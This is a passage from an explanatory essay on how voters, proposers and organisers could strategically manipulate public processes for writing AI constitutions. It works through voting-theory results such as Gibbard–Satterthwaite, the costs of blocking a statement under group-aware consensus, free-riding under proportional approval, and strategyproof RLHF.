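# Strategic manipulation when many people help write an AI's principles

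## How the public has helped write AI principles, and who can influence the result

An AI constitution is a written list of principles that a developer trains an AI model to follow. Developers usually write the list themselves, but since 2023 Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, have each asked about a thousand members of the public for help. Participants proposed sentences about how a model should behave, voted on other people's sentences, or ranked sample answers. The organisers then turned this input into text.

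Strategic manipulation means, roughly, trying to influence the result of such a process other than by giving one's honest view. A participant might vote against a sentence she agrees with because it competes with one she prefers. She might submit one idea five times in different words. An organiser might delete a proposal or merge it into another. Voting theorists have analysed tactics like these in elections for decades, and much of their work applies here. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has reported a deliberate attack on its exercise, so the concern is based on theorems, simulations and experience with other kinds of vote.

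### How a list of principles trains a model

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes how a model can learn from such a list without human labels for harmful answers. The training has two stages. In the first, the researchers gave a model a prompt designed to draw out a harmful answer, such as a request for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi. After it answered, they picked a principle at random, told the model to criticise its answer in light of that principle, and then told it to rewrite the answer. They did this four times for each of roughly 183,000 prompts, picking at random again each time, and trained a second model on the rewritten answers.

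In the second stage, the newly trained model produces two answers to the same prompt. Another model, the feedback model, is given the conversation, one randomly drawn principle and the two answers, labelled A and B, and is asked which answer fits the principle better. The probabilities it assigns to A and B become a training label. Many of these labels, mixed with human judgements of helpfulness, are used to train a preference model, which scores answers. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the main model towards answers that score well.

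Each comparison is therefore judged by a single principle. If every principle on a list of *k* is equally likely to be selected, each is used in about 1/*k* of the comparisons. That is one in 16 for the list that Bai and colleagues wrote, and one in 75 for the list from Anthropic's public process the following year. An idea that appears in two principles is used twice as often, which is one reason organisers care about duplicates. Wording also matters, because the feedback model has little guidance beyond the principle's text.

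### Collective Constitutional AI, step by step

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a San Francisco organisation that experiments with public input into AI, set out to let members of the public write a list of principles for an AI. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) documented the procedure, from recruitment to the trained model, in *Collective Constitutional AI*. An earlier Anthropic post with the same title also lists the judgement calls the organisers made.

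A survey company recruited 1,002 US adults to match the population by age, gender, income and region. Screening limited the sample to people who had recently talked with friends or family about generative AI and had read news about it, because pilots without this filter had produced a lot of off-topic submissions. Huang and colleagues assumed that the filter would not bias the sample much, because 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023. But the screening required more than having heard of ChatGPT, so the sample is better described as Americans who were already following AI.

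The participants used a modified version of Polis, an open-source platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own for others to vote on. A statement becomes a principle only if it enters the constitution. The organisers started the voting with 21 seed statements, seven of them modelled on Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants had to vote on at least 30 statements, or on all of them if there were fewer, before submitting their own, which cut down on duplicates and nonsense.

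The 1,002 participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. That is about 38 votes per person, but Huang and colleagues report an average of 34. The difference may be because the organisers removed some invalid participants from the raw data.

The Collective Intelligence Project alone moderated the submissions, using criteria fixed in advance. It removed statements that were duplicate, hateful, nonsensical, irrelevant or technically infeasible. Where possible, the organisers rewrote a statement instead of deleting it, changing "Never sexually harass" to "The AI should never sexually harass users," for example. They dropped "The AI should report illegal activity" because they judged that no change to the constitution could give the model that ability. After moderation, 275 statements remained, about a quarter of the number submitted. A typical participant voted on at most about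 one in seven of them, and each statement received at most about 140 votes on average. With so few votes per statement, a fairly small number of people could have changed a statement's score.

The organisers then had to decide which of the 275 statements had enough support. Polis's standard statistics sorted the participants into two opinion groups by their voting patterns. The organisers scored each statement by multiplying its estimated agreement rates in the two groups. Strong dissent in either group therefore lowers a statement's score, which is known as group-aware consensus. To set the cut-off, they counted 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's own constitution, then accepted statements from the top of the ranking until the public list also held 95 ideas. That put the threshold at 0.723, so a statement with 90% agreement in one group and 80% in the other, which scores 0.72, would just have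 missed. Two opposed seed statements, one placing the common good above individual rights and the other placing individual liberty above collective welfare, both failed for lack of agreement across the groups.

Three people then merged overlapping statements by hand, working independently and settling their differences by consensus. The organisers reworded the merged statements as instructions to a model, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful." Anthropic published the resulting constitution of 75 principles beside its own list of 58 in *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process*. About half of the concepts in the two lists overlap.

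Nine of the 21 seed statements reappear in the final 75, either alone or merged with participants' statements. Huang and colleagues think it unlikely that the seeds made a material difference, since only the earliest voters were especially likely to see them. The overlap does not refute this, because participants submitted statements nearly identical to several seeds and might have done so without the seeds. Still, whoever writes the seed statements is proposing principles as well as organising the process.

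Anthropic then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. They did equally well on tests of general knowledge and arithmetic, but the model with the public constitution showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test. Individual principles sometimes had a visible effect on the answers. The public list includes "Choose the response that is least scary", and when the researchers requested a very scary story about death, the public model declined while the other wrote one. Another public principle favours responses that indicate "learning from mistakes and improvement". When the researchers asked the models whether they could learn new things, the public model answered "Absolutely!", while the other replied that its knowledge did not change after training. Few of the people who voted for that principle can have intended the public model's answer.

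These are hand-picked examples, from prompts that the researchers wrote to bring out differences, and Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of how closely either model followed its constitution. Getting a principle onto the list can clearly affect a model's answers, but nobody measured the average size of that effect. The study's findings about language models are now dated, since it used small models from 2023 and Anthropic has since abandoned constitutions of this form, but its record of who decided what, and at which step, is still useful.

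### OpenAI's 2025 exercise, and what both companies did next

For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, all able to read English. Each participant reviewed between five and 20 prompts, which OpenAI had selected because the ideal answer might be a matter of opinion. For each prompt, participants ranked four candidate answers, explained the ranking, scored some ready-made rubrics (short criteria for grading an answer) and wrote rubrics of their own. OpenAI did not ask them to read or vote on its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave and serves as a constitution.

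OpenAI also built a reasoning model that ranked the same answers according to the Spec. The participants agreed with it about 80% of the time. Where they disagreed, OpenAI looked for changes to the Spec in two ways. In one, a researcher studied the responses as a whole and proposed new wording, and a model then judged whether the participants' explanations supported the intent behind the new wording. In the other, a reasoning model drafted changes, and software kept those that brought the Spec-based ranking closer to the participants' ranking. OpenAI staff then weighed the proposals from both methods against safety policy and product plans, adopting some, deferring others and setting the rest aside. OpenAI acknowledges that it did not check the final proposals with the participants.

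A participant who wanted to manipulate the result would struggle to target a particular rule, because she cannot nominate one and, when she ranks four answers, does not know which rule, if any, her ranking will affect. The same design leaves nearly all the remaining influence with the company, which picked the questions, inferred the rules from the answers and decided which rules to adopt.

Later documents from both companies describe the public as a source of advice. In January 2026 Anthropic replaced its list of standalone principles with a long text meant to explain to Claude the reasons for the behaviour it wants. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the *California Law Review*, also describes this change. Anthropic sought feedback on the new text from outside experts and earlier Claude models, and its announcement mentions no public vote. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*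 credits many people "at Anthropic and beyond" and several Claude models. In March 2026 the company published an opinion study, listed in Anthropic's *Societal Impacts*, in which nearly 81,000 Claude users described how they use AI and what they hope and fear from it. The study gave them no list of principles to accept or reject. Lawfare pointed out that it remains an open question whether outsiders who examine the constitution will gain meaningful authority to amend it.

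According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), any employee may propose a change to the Model Spec, and a group from several departments approves the final text. Public feedback is one input among several, and the company says it is still investing in collective alignment. On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five underlying values, as it announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*.

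This shift from lists to long explanatory documents affects what people could manipulate. Votes can decide which statements go on a list, but the content of a continuous text depends more on who writes it.

### A constitution as an elected committee

*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) suggests treating the choice of a constitution as a multi-winner election, in which voters choose a fixed number of winners from a larger set of candidates, as when club members elect a committee. Here the candidates are values, and the winners form the constitution. Each of *n* participants casts a ballot on a set *C* of candidate statements, and a voting rule turns the ballots into a winning subset *W* of size *k*. In Collective Constitutional AI, *C* held 275 statements, and *k* corresponded to the organisers' target of 95 ideas.

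This view is attractive because theorists already know a good deal about committee elections, including which rules secure a fair share of seats for minorities and which reward insincere ballots. Bachmann and colleagues observe that Collective Constitutional AI did not use such results and offers no formal guarantees.

The analogy with electing a committee is imperfect. Candidates for a club committee are known before the vote and don't change after it. On Polis, participants add statements during the voting, nobody votes on all of them, and the organisers merge and reword the winners afterwards. Members of a real committee also deliberate and can outvote a colleague with odd ideas. Constitutional AI instead picks one principle at random for each comparison of responses and applies it alone, although the preference model later blends all those judgments into a single score. An eccentric principle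 that barely makes the list is therefore as likely to be picked as the most popular one.

### Voters, proposers and organisers

People can influence the result as voters, as proposers or as organisers, and the opportunities differ by role.

| Role | Collective Constitutional AI (2023) | OpenAI's exercise (2025) | Possible attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter | 1,002 recruited adults, voting on statements | About 1,000 recruited people, ranking answers | Misstating a view; coordinating votes |
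| Proposer | The same adults, after 30 votes; the organisers, through the seeds | Mainly staff and models; participants only through rubrics and explanations | Choosing what to submit or withhold; splitting or bundling ideas |
| Organiser | Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project | OpenAI | Choosing participants; deleting, merging or rewording; moving the cut-off |

Strategic voting means misstating one's view to get a better result. Strategic proposing means choosing which statements to submit or hold back for their effect on the outcome. It includes splitting one idea into several statements and bundling several ideas so that people must accept or reject them together. In voting theory, control means changing a result by altering the options, the electorate or the procedure rather than the votes themselves. It does not refer to controlling an AI system.

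A small invented example shows all three. Ten participants choose two statements by top-*k* approval, which selects the *k* statements with the most approvals. Eight approve of "be honest", six of "be friendly" and five of "be brief", so honesty and friendliness win. If two participants who like both friendliness and brevity, but care more about brevity, withhold their approval from "be friendly", it falls to four and "be brief" takes its place. A proposer could get a different result by submitting honesty twice, as "tell the truth" and "do not lie". If the same eight people approve both, the two versions of honesty take both places. The organiser can add "be brief" without changing any votes, either by extending the list to three places or by excluding "be friendly" as too vague.

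Participants also know less than the organisers. A participant on Polis votes without knowing where the cut-off will fall or how the software will group her. The organisers could see every vote by the time they merged statements and applied the threshold, so they could have used that knowledge to bias the constitution. Huang and colleagues say that they tried to edit as little as possible to avoid this, and nothing in their record suggests otherwise. Recruitment also makes it harder for participants to coordinate, because a pressure group cannot simply sign up its members when a survey company picks the sample, as it could in a process open to everyone.

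An organiser that is also the developer has a further advantage, because it keeps making decisions after the list of principles is final. Anthropic trained both models on the same set of prompts and later called this "likely a mistake", because some of the public principles may have had no bearing on those prompts. A principle can therefore be chosen fairly and still almost never affect the model's training. Bachmann and colleagues leave the developer out of their set of stakeholders because it ultimately decides what the system looks like, and so can influence it in ways that no voter can.

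### Where persuasion ends and manipulation begins

Some attempts to influence the result are easy to judge. If a participant convinces others that a model should admit its mistakes, their votes are sincere. But a participant who clicks "disagree" on a statement she supports, hoping to push it below the cut-off, is misreporting her view. Most cases between these two are harder to judge.

When the organisers of Collective Constitutional AI merged similar statements, they found 13 on honesty and accuracy alone, one of them a seed statement. Anthropic explains that such duplicates can arise innocently, because Polis shows different statements to different people and a participant may never learn that somebody has already made her point. A coordinated campaign would leave the same pattern in the data. Anthropic merged the duplicates to avoid accidentally giving some ideas extra weight. It conceded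 that keeping them would, in a sense, have preserved majority opinion better, and said it was unsure whether it had made the right choice. The 13 statements can be evidence that many people care about honesty and also a way for one idea to count 13 times.

Even a sincere vote is hard to define on a platform with three buttons. "Disagree" may mean that a participant thinks a statement is wrong, or only that it does not deserve one of a limited number of places. A participant who agrees only with her few favourite statements is voting tactically, but she has no other way to show that they matter most to her. Huang and colleagues note that they did not give extra weight to principles that people considered more important.

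Opinions also differ on whether tactical voting is objectionable. One can argue that everyone has the same right to use a ballot as they see fit, and that if insincere voting works, the voting rule is at fault. The counterargument is that tactical voting favours people with time, information and organisation, and distorts the measurement of public opinion. This distortion is especially important here because Anthropic and OpenAI both offered their results as evidence of what the public thinks, and a false vote damages that evidence even when it changes no principle. More discussion among participants, which Huang and colleagues recommend for future exercises, would produce better-considered opinions but also give would-be allies a place to coordinate.

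Organisers face a difficulty because the same edit could be honest tidying or a deliberate attempt to skew the result. Anthropic responded by publishing its judgement calls and noted that "reasonable people can disagree with our decisions". This disclosure lets outsiders test how an edit changed the list, whatever the reason for it. Voting theorists also set motive aside and ask whether a different ballot, proposal or procedure would have changed the result to somebody's advantage.

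## Voting insincerely on principles

A voting rule is strategyproof if no participant can gain by misreporting her view, whatever the others do. Whether a rule is strategyproof depends on both the rule and what participants want. A rule that is strategyproof when people simply like or dislike each statement may not be when they like some statements more than others.

### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

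In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved the best-known result about insincere voting. It covers rules that pick a single winner from voters' rankings without using chance. If voters may rank the options in any order and at least three options can win, the only strategyproof rules are dictatorships, in which the same voter always gets her favourite among the options that can win.

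With two options, majority voting is strategyproof, because a vote for the option you like less can only help it win. With three, a voter whose favourite has no chance may do better by voting for her second choice. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) uses this example to introduce the problem to AI researchers. By the theorem, every non-dictatorial rule of this kind has some situation in which a voter can gain by voting insincerely. The theorem does not show that such situations are common, or that voters would recognise one.

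Conitzer and colleagues add that voters have less incentive to manipulate if they do not know how others will vote or which rule the organisers will use. But they warn against relying on this ignorance, and compare doing so to protecting a computer by keeping its design secret.

### Yes/no votes on many statements

Participants on Polis do not rank options, and a constitution has many winning statements, so the theorem does not apply directly. One could still apply it by treating each possible list of principles as a single option, which gives 2^275 options for 275 statements. If participants could rank those lists in any order, every deterministic rule except dictatorship would sometimes reward an insincere vote.

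Most people tend to judge each statement on its own merits. Someone who wants a model to respect privacy, for example, will usually want this whether or not the list also mentions humour. If all participants always judge statements this way, a separate majority vote on each one is strategyproof. A participant who wants a statement on the list can only reduce its chances by clicking "disagree", and her vote on it doesn't affect any other statement.

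*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for AI training. It assumes that preferences are linear, meaning that the value a person places on an answer is a weighted sum of the answer's features. Each issue is a choice between two answers that the trained model will face. The paper shows that a rule is strategyproof if it settles each issue by its own vote, counts only which answer each person prefers and never lets extra support hurt an answer. The rule has to ignore how strongly people feel, because otherwise they could gain by exaggerating. The classical results are more negative because they allow a wider range of preferences. The same reasoning applies to votes on statements, except where principles are logically linked, so that a participant's view of one depends on whether another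 is on the list.

A practical drawback of separate votes is that the organisers cannot control the length of the list. Huang and colleagues report that the median statement in Collective Constitutional AI had a group-aware consensus score of 0.70. With two groups, a statement can reach that score only if at least 70% of each group agrees with it. A simple majority rule would therefore have accepted at least half of the 275 statements. The organisers instead stopped at 95 ideas, which made the statements compete for places.

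Insincere voting does not always help, even when statements compete for places on the list. *Proportionality and Strategyproofness in Multiwinner Elections* (Peters, 2021) explains that top-*k* approval is strategyproof if each participant likes some statements, dislikes the rest, and wants as many of the liked ones as possible on the list. If a participant withholds approval from a statement she likes, she may push it off the list, and at best another statement she likes takes its place. If she approves a statement she dislikes, she can only help it onto the list. Neither tactic gets more of the statements she likes onto the list than an honest ballot would.

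Top-*k* approval is no longer strategyproof once people like some statements more than others. The two participants who withheld approval from "be friendly" to get "be brief" onto the list gave up one statement they liked for another, and would have gained nothing if they had liked both equally. Strategyproofness also covers only how people vote, so people can still manipulate top-*k* approval by submitting many near-identical statements.

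### Averages and medians

Ratings let people express how strongly they feel, but also let them exaggerate. Conitzer and colleagues give an example in which three people rate an answer from 0 to 10. Two give it a 6, and the third thinks it deserves a 3. If she reports 3, the average is 5. If she reports 0 instead, the average falls to 4, which is closer to her own view.

The median, or middle rating, is 6 whether she reports 3 or 0. More generally, someone whose honest rating is below the median can change the median only by reporting a number above it, which moves the result further from her own view. The median is therefore strategyproof if people only want a result close to their honest ratings.

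When ratings are averaged, the other two can exaggerate as well. If they raise their ratings from 6 to 9, the average of 0, 9 and 9 is back at 6, where they want it. This cancels out her lie, but now none of the three ratings is honest.

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, analysed this kind of contest between two groups. They started from the Moral Machine, a project that asked millions of people whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. Other researchers had proposed summarising each person's answers as a set of weights, one for each feature of the situation, and averaging the weights across the population. To isolate the effect of averaging, Feffer and colleagues simplified the population to a majority and a minority, with everyone in a group sharing the same weights. They then asked how often each group gets its way when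 the two disagree.

The minority wins less than its proportional share of disputed cases even if everyone is honest. Since only the relative sizes of the weights matter, each group's preferences can be drawn as an arrow, and the angle between the arrows measures how much the groups disagree. In this model, a minority of 30% wins about 26% of the disputed cases if the arrows are at right angles, and only about 13% if they are 150 degrees apart.

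Strategic reporting makes matters worse for the minority. The majority can always choose a report that makes the average exactly match its own true preferences, whatever weights the minority reports. So if the two groups reach a Nash equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing its report, the majority wins every disputed case. No equilibrium exists when the groups are close in size and nearly opposite in their views. For a minority of 45%, the angle between the groups' preferences has to be at least about 125 degrees. Feffer and colleagues argue informally that group members need not conspire, as long as they know roughly where the average lies and how large the groups are.

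Taking the median of each weight separately removes the incentive to lie in this model. However, the majority then wins every disputed case even when everyone is honest, because more than half of the reports are identical.

Random dictatorship is better for the minority. The organiser draws one person at random and adopts her preferences, so a minority of 30% gets its way 30% of the time. Nobody has a reason to lie, since a person's report matters only if she is drawn. Feffer and colleagues note that economists have nevertheless found the method unattractive, because it leaves much to chance and ignores everyone except the person drawn.

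Wojtowicz and colleagues show that a developer could avoid an actual lottery by using a single model that varies its answers, which can usually give everyone the same expected benefit as the random draw. They also prove that the loss in total welfare has no upper limit. The loss can be large when a few people care intensely about something and a large majority mildly prefers the opposite, since a random draw will usually follow the majority. This pattern did not occur in four real datasets, on kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers, and the losses were limited.

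A vote with only "agree" and "disagree" avoids much of this trouble. The share of people who agree is still an average, but someone who hates a statement can't lower that share any more than someone who mildly dislikes it. The median vote is the majority's answer.

### What it takes to block a statement

Collective Constitutional AI combined yes/no votes in a less familiar way. For a statement *s*, the group-aware consensus score is

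GAC(*s*) = P(agree | group 1, *s*) × P(agree | group 2, *s*) × …

with one factor for each opinion group. Each factor is the number of "agree" votes in the group divided by all the votes the group cast on the statement. By this definition, a "pass" lowers the score as much as a "disagree" does, if passes count as votes.

*Group Informed Consensus*, an explanation from the Computational Democracy Project, the nonprofit behind Polis, presents the product as a defence against the tyranny of the majority. Even a small group can keep a statement from scoring highly if its members are united against it. But the formula counts sincere and tactical votes the same way, so people can also use this protection to block a statement for reasons other than sincere opposition.

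The effective cut-off was 0.723, the square of about 0.85. With two groups, a statement therefore needed about 85% agreement in each, or unanimous support in one and at least 73% in the other.

Suppose that 95% of each group agrees with a statement, which gives it a comfortable score of about 0.90. On average a statement received about 139 votes, so assume that each group cast 70 of them. In group B, 95% of 70 is 66.5 "agree" votes. If *x* further members of group B vote "disagree", the statement fails when

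0.95 × 66.5 / (70 + *x*) < 0.723.

The smallest whole number that satisfies this is 18. The Computational Democracy Project suggests adding 1 to the number of "agree" votes and 2 to the total, which stabilises estimates based on few votes. With that adjustment in both groups, 16 votes are enough.

The same formula gives the cost of other attacks, here without the adjustment:

| Starting position | Attack | Votes needed |
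|---|---|---|
| 95% agreement in both groups, 70 votes in each | Extra "disagree" votes in B | 18 |
| The same | Members of B switch from "agree" to "disagree" | 14 |
| 80% agreement in both groups, 70 votes in each | Extra "agree" votes in B, to lift the statement over the cut-off | 76 |
| 95% agreement in both groups, 120 votes in A and 20 in B | Extra "disagree" votes in B | 5 |
| The same | Extra "disagree" votes in A | 30 |

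Blocking a popular statement is much easier than promoting a moderately popular one because the cut-off is high. If a statement needs 85% agreement, it takes between five and six "agree" votes to offset one "disagree". Dividing the vote by group adds almost nothing to a blocker's power if the groups are equal in size. Under a plain requirement of 85% agreement among all voters, 17 extra "disagree" votes would still block the same statement. A handful of votes in the smaller group becomes decisive only when that group is much smaller than the other.

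The figure of 18 assumes, among other things, that every attacker sees the target statement. Participants cast about 34 votes each, and there were 275 statements at the end. If the platform showed statements at random and attackers voted no more than average, it would take about 145 attackers to produce 18 votes on the target. That is more than a seventh of the sample, far more than a pressure group could expect to place in it. But 18 attackers would be enough if they kept voting until they had seen every statement.

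The calculation also assumes that the cut-off is known and fixed. Attackers would have had to guess how many votes they needed, although they could have cast more to be safe. Pushing one statement below the cut-off would also have let in the next-ranked statement, which they might not have liked any better.

Finally, the attackers have to end up in group B, and the software assigns participants to groups. *The Structure of Bridging* (Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, 2026) describes how Polis fills the gaps in the table of votes with estimates, places participants on a plane so that people who vote alike are close together, and divides them into clusters. Where the attackers land matters a great deal when the groups are unequal, but hardly at all when they are equal.

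This gives participants another reason to vote insincerely. A participant's votes on all statements together determine her group, so her vote on one statement can affect the scores of others. Suppose group A casts 120 votes on a statement and group B casts 20, and 80% of each agree. One more "agree" vote from B would raise the score about six times as much as one from A. A participant who wants more influence could therefore imitate the smaller group on statements that divide the two. Those statements are unlikely to win broad agreement anyway, so she would lose little by lying about them. The consensus rule is therefore not strategyproof, even for people who simply like or dislike each statement.

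A determined faction might even form its own group. If its members voted alike and differently enough from everyone else, the software might classify them as a third group, and the score would gain a third factor. A statement with 95% agreement in each of the first two groups would then fail unless about 80% of the third group also agreed. The Computational Democracy Project acknowledges that the score can vary significantly with the choice of groups.

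Blair and colleagues also criticise Polis for dividing participants into groups in only one way, which may miss other important disagreements. They show that multiplying the groups' support rates can favour a lopsided statement. Suppose two groups contain 70% and 30% of participants, and 60% of all participants agree with each of two statements. The first statement has 60% support in both groups and scores 0.36. The second has unanimous support in the smaller group but 43% in the larger, and scores 0.43.

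Remesh, another deliberation platform, scores a statement by its lowest agreement rate in any group instead of the product. This reverses the order of the two statements, but it also makes blocking easier. With a cut-off of 85%, nine extra "disagree" votes in group B would block the statement that took 18 to block under the product rule, because strong support in group A no longer compensates for weaker support in B.

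Blair and colleagues propose an alternative without fixed groups. For every other statement, it divides the participants into those who approve of that statement and those who do not, checks how well the statement being scored does on both sides, and averages the results. In their experiments this was much more robust than Polis's method when votes were missing, but they did not test it against deliberate attacks. A participant could no longer gain by being placed in a small group, but the score would depend on which other statements people had submitted.

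### Free-riding under proportional rules

Top-*k* approval can leave large minorities with nothing. In an example from Peters, five voters approve of *a*, *b* and *c*, four others approve only of *d*, and there are three places to fill. The five voters' favourites take all three, although the other four voters make up more than a third of the electorate. Proportional rules are meant to prevent this by giving each sufficiently large like-minded group places in proportion to its size.

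A well-known example is proportional approval voting. It scores each possible set of winning statements by giving every voter 1 point for the first winner she approves of, half a point for the second, a third of a point for the third, and so on. The set with the highest total wins. The sequential version fills the places one at a time. Each ballot counts fully until a statement on it wins, then counts half until a second one wins, then a third, and so on. Groups that have already won something therefore have less influence over the remaining places, which helps groups that have not.

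This gives voters a reason to appear worse off than they are. Suppose that 13 people choose two of three statements as principles: *a*, "protect privacy"; *b*, "defend free speech"; and *c*, "do not lie". Four people approve of *a* and *c*, six of *b* and *c*, and three only of *c*. The table shows the count under the sequential rule.

| Ballots | First place | Second place | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
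| Everyone is sincere | *c* 13, *b* 6, *a* 4 | *b* 3, *a* 2 | *c* and *b* |
| The four drop *c* | *c* 9, *b* 6, *a* 4 | *a* 4, *b* 3 | *c* and *a* |
| The four and the six drop *c* | *b* 6, *a* 4, *c* 3 | *a* 4, *c* 3 | *b* and *a* |

If everyone is sincere, *c* wins the first place and all 13 ballots then count half, so *b* beats *a* by 3 to 2. If the four privacy supporters pretend not to care about honesty, *c* still wins the first place without them. Their ballots keep their full weight, so *a* beats *b* by 4 to 3. The four get both principles they wanted, and free speech is left out. The non-sequential version of the rule gives the same result in all three cases.

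Theorists call this free-riding, because the four rely on others to elect a statement they also support. It is risky if several groups try it. In the last row, the free-speech supporters also drop *c*, the one principle that all 13 people support, and it does not make the list.

A single voter can sometimes gain by free-riding. Peters gives an example with five voters and three places, in which three voters approve of *a*, *b* and *c*, and two approve of *a*, *b* and *d*. Proportional approval voting elects *a*, *b* and *c*. If one of the last two voters claims to approve only of *d*, the rule elects *a*, *b* and *d* instead, so she gets all three options she wanted. Peters notes that doing the opposite, approving of additional options, never helps under this rule.

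To free-ride safely, a participant has to know which statements will win without her vote. This is not hard to guess for the most popular principles. The highest consensus score in Collective Constitutional AI was 0.96, and most people could have predicted without a poll that statements about honesty would do well. If many participants reasoned this way, the votes would understate support for the principles the public agrees on most.

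No cleverer proportional rule can remove the problem entirely. Peters proves that if there are at least three places, more statements than places, and a number of voters that is a multiple of the number of places, no rule based on approval ballots can meet all of these conditions:

- **Proportionality.** Suppose voters fall into separate camps, so that any two ballots are either identical or have nothing in common. If at least *n*/*k* of the *n* voters approve of one statement and nothing else, that statement wins one of the *k* places.
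- **Strategyproofness.** No voter can, by leaving statements she likes off her ballot, keep every liked statement that would have won anyway and gain another.
- **Weak efficiency.** The rule never elects a statement that nobody approves of while enough others have some support.

These requirements are modest. The first applies only to voters who agree completely, and the second rules out only one kind of lie. Peters first published the theorem in 2018 and later added the third condition to repair a gap in the proof.

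A computer search found the core of the proof, which people can check by hand. It uses three voters, three places and four statements. One voter approves *a* and *b*, the second only *c*, and the third only *d*. Proportionality requires electing *c* and *d*, so the last place goes to *a* or *b*. Suppose it goes to *a*. Peters then changes one ballot at a time, and at each step the conditions leave only one possible result. Eventually the third voter approves both *a* and *d*, but the rule has to elect *a*, *b* and *c*. If she drops *a* from her ballot, the ballots are the same as at the start, and the rule elects *a*, *c* and *d*. She has gained *d* and kept *a* by free-riding, which strategyproofness forbids.

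The theorem does not cover the example with 13 people, which has only two places, or strictly cover an exercise the size of Collective Constitutional AI, because 1,002 is not a multiple of 95. Using a somewhat stronger form of proportionality, Peters proves a second version for any number of voters that is at least the square of the number of places. With 1,002 participants, that covers lists of 3 to 31 principles. The question is open for longer lists, although Peters thinks the impossibility may well hold for large elections in general. Organisers who want a proportional constitution should therefore expect some incentive to free-ride.

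### Training directly on people's choices

Developers can also train a model without a written list of principles. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people called labellers compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains the model towards the answers they prefer. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens if labellers choose strategically to pull the model towards their own preferences.

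They found that two recent methods designed for labellers with differing preferences are not strategyproof. One is designed to maximise the labellers' total benefit from the model's behaviour. Suppose one labeller cares only about friendliness and another only about detail. Answer *a* contains half a unit of each quality, while answer *b* contains three quarters of a unit of friendliness and no detail. If both labellers are honest, *a* wins with a total benefit of 1 against 0.75. But the first labeller can make choices that suggest she dislikes detail as much as she likes friendliness. This cancels the second labeller's preference, so *b* wins by 0.75 to 0.5. The first labeller's benefit rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the second's falls from 0.5 to zero.

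The damage can be far greater. Kleine Buening and colleagues construct a case in which one labeller pretends to care strongly about a feature that nobody, including her, cares about, because the answer she slightly prefers has a lot of it. The method then selects that answer, and the other labellers lose nearly all the benefit they would otherwise have got.

Making the method strategyproof can also greatly reduce the average benefit to labellers. In the worst case, any strategyproof method provably achieves at most 1/*L* of the best possible average benefit, where *L* is the number of labellers, even with unlimited data. With ten labellers, the limit is a tenth.

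The proof builds on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. It concerns a single choice among many answers, which labellers may rank in any order. A strategyproof method that always gives the same result for the same reports must either follow one fixed labeller or choose only between two fixed answers. Suppose it follows one labeller, whose favourite answer is almost worthless to everyone else. Her second choice is worth nearly as much to her and is everyone else's favourite, but the method still picks her first. If the method instead chooses between two fixed answers, both may be almost worthless to everybody. Gibbard later showed that strategyproof methods that use chance are mixtures of these two types, and the bound holds for them as well. But the bound describes the worst case, and real labellers may agree far more than the ones in the proof.

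To do better, Kleine Buening and colleagues use the median and make further assumptions. Their method estimates from each labeller's comparisons how much she values each feature, then takes the median for each feature separately. Because the estimates are uncertain, it considers all plausible medians and selects the behaviour that does best under the least favourable of them. If labellers could report their values directly, honesty would always be their best strategy. With estimates, a labeller may still gain a little by answering dishonestly, because an error can make the median for some feature positive when it should be negative. The possible gain shrinks as each labeller makes more comparisons, provided that the comparisons cover the range of things the model might do.

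The most demanding assumption is that the model can adjust every feature independently. For example, it must be able to become friendlier without becoming less brief. But many of the disputes a constitution has to settle are about features that conflict, such as openness and caution.

The method's guarantee also needs a lot of data to be useful. The bound on the lost benefit has two parts, which are roughly proportional to √(*d*/*L*) and *L*√(*d*/*n*), where *d* is the number of features, *L* is the number of labellers and *n* is the number of comparisons each labeller makes. More labellers reduce the first part but increase the second. With 1,000 labellers, the second part becomes small only when each makes well over a million comparisons per feature. In OpenAI's 2025 exercise, participants ranked four answers to each of at most 20 prompts, which gives at most 120 pairwise comparisons each.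 The method might work well with much less data than the bound requires, but at the scale of that exercise the guarantee has no practical value.

Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the standard form of RLHF, which pools all comparisons without recording who made them, is strategyproof in an idealised case. In this case, labellers always choose the answer they prefer, and the finished model faces the same mix of questions as in training. Pooling then works like a separate vote on each comparison, and how strongly a labeller feels has no influence. This is consistent with the examples from Kleine Buening and colleagues, which concern methods that estimate how strongly each labeller feels.

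Real labellers are less consistent. A labeller who only slightly prefers one of two kinds of answer may choose it 60% of the time. Under pooling, she has less influence than someone who always chooses the same kind, and she can gain influence by always choosing the kind she prefers.

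## Choosing which principles to propose

So far the list of statements has been fixed, so participants could influence the result only by voting. On Polis, however, participants write most of the statements. Someone who votes honestly can still influence the result by choosing which statements to submit or withhold.

### How a loser can change the winner

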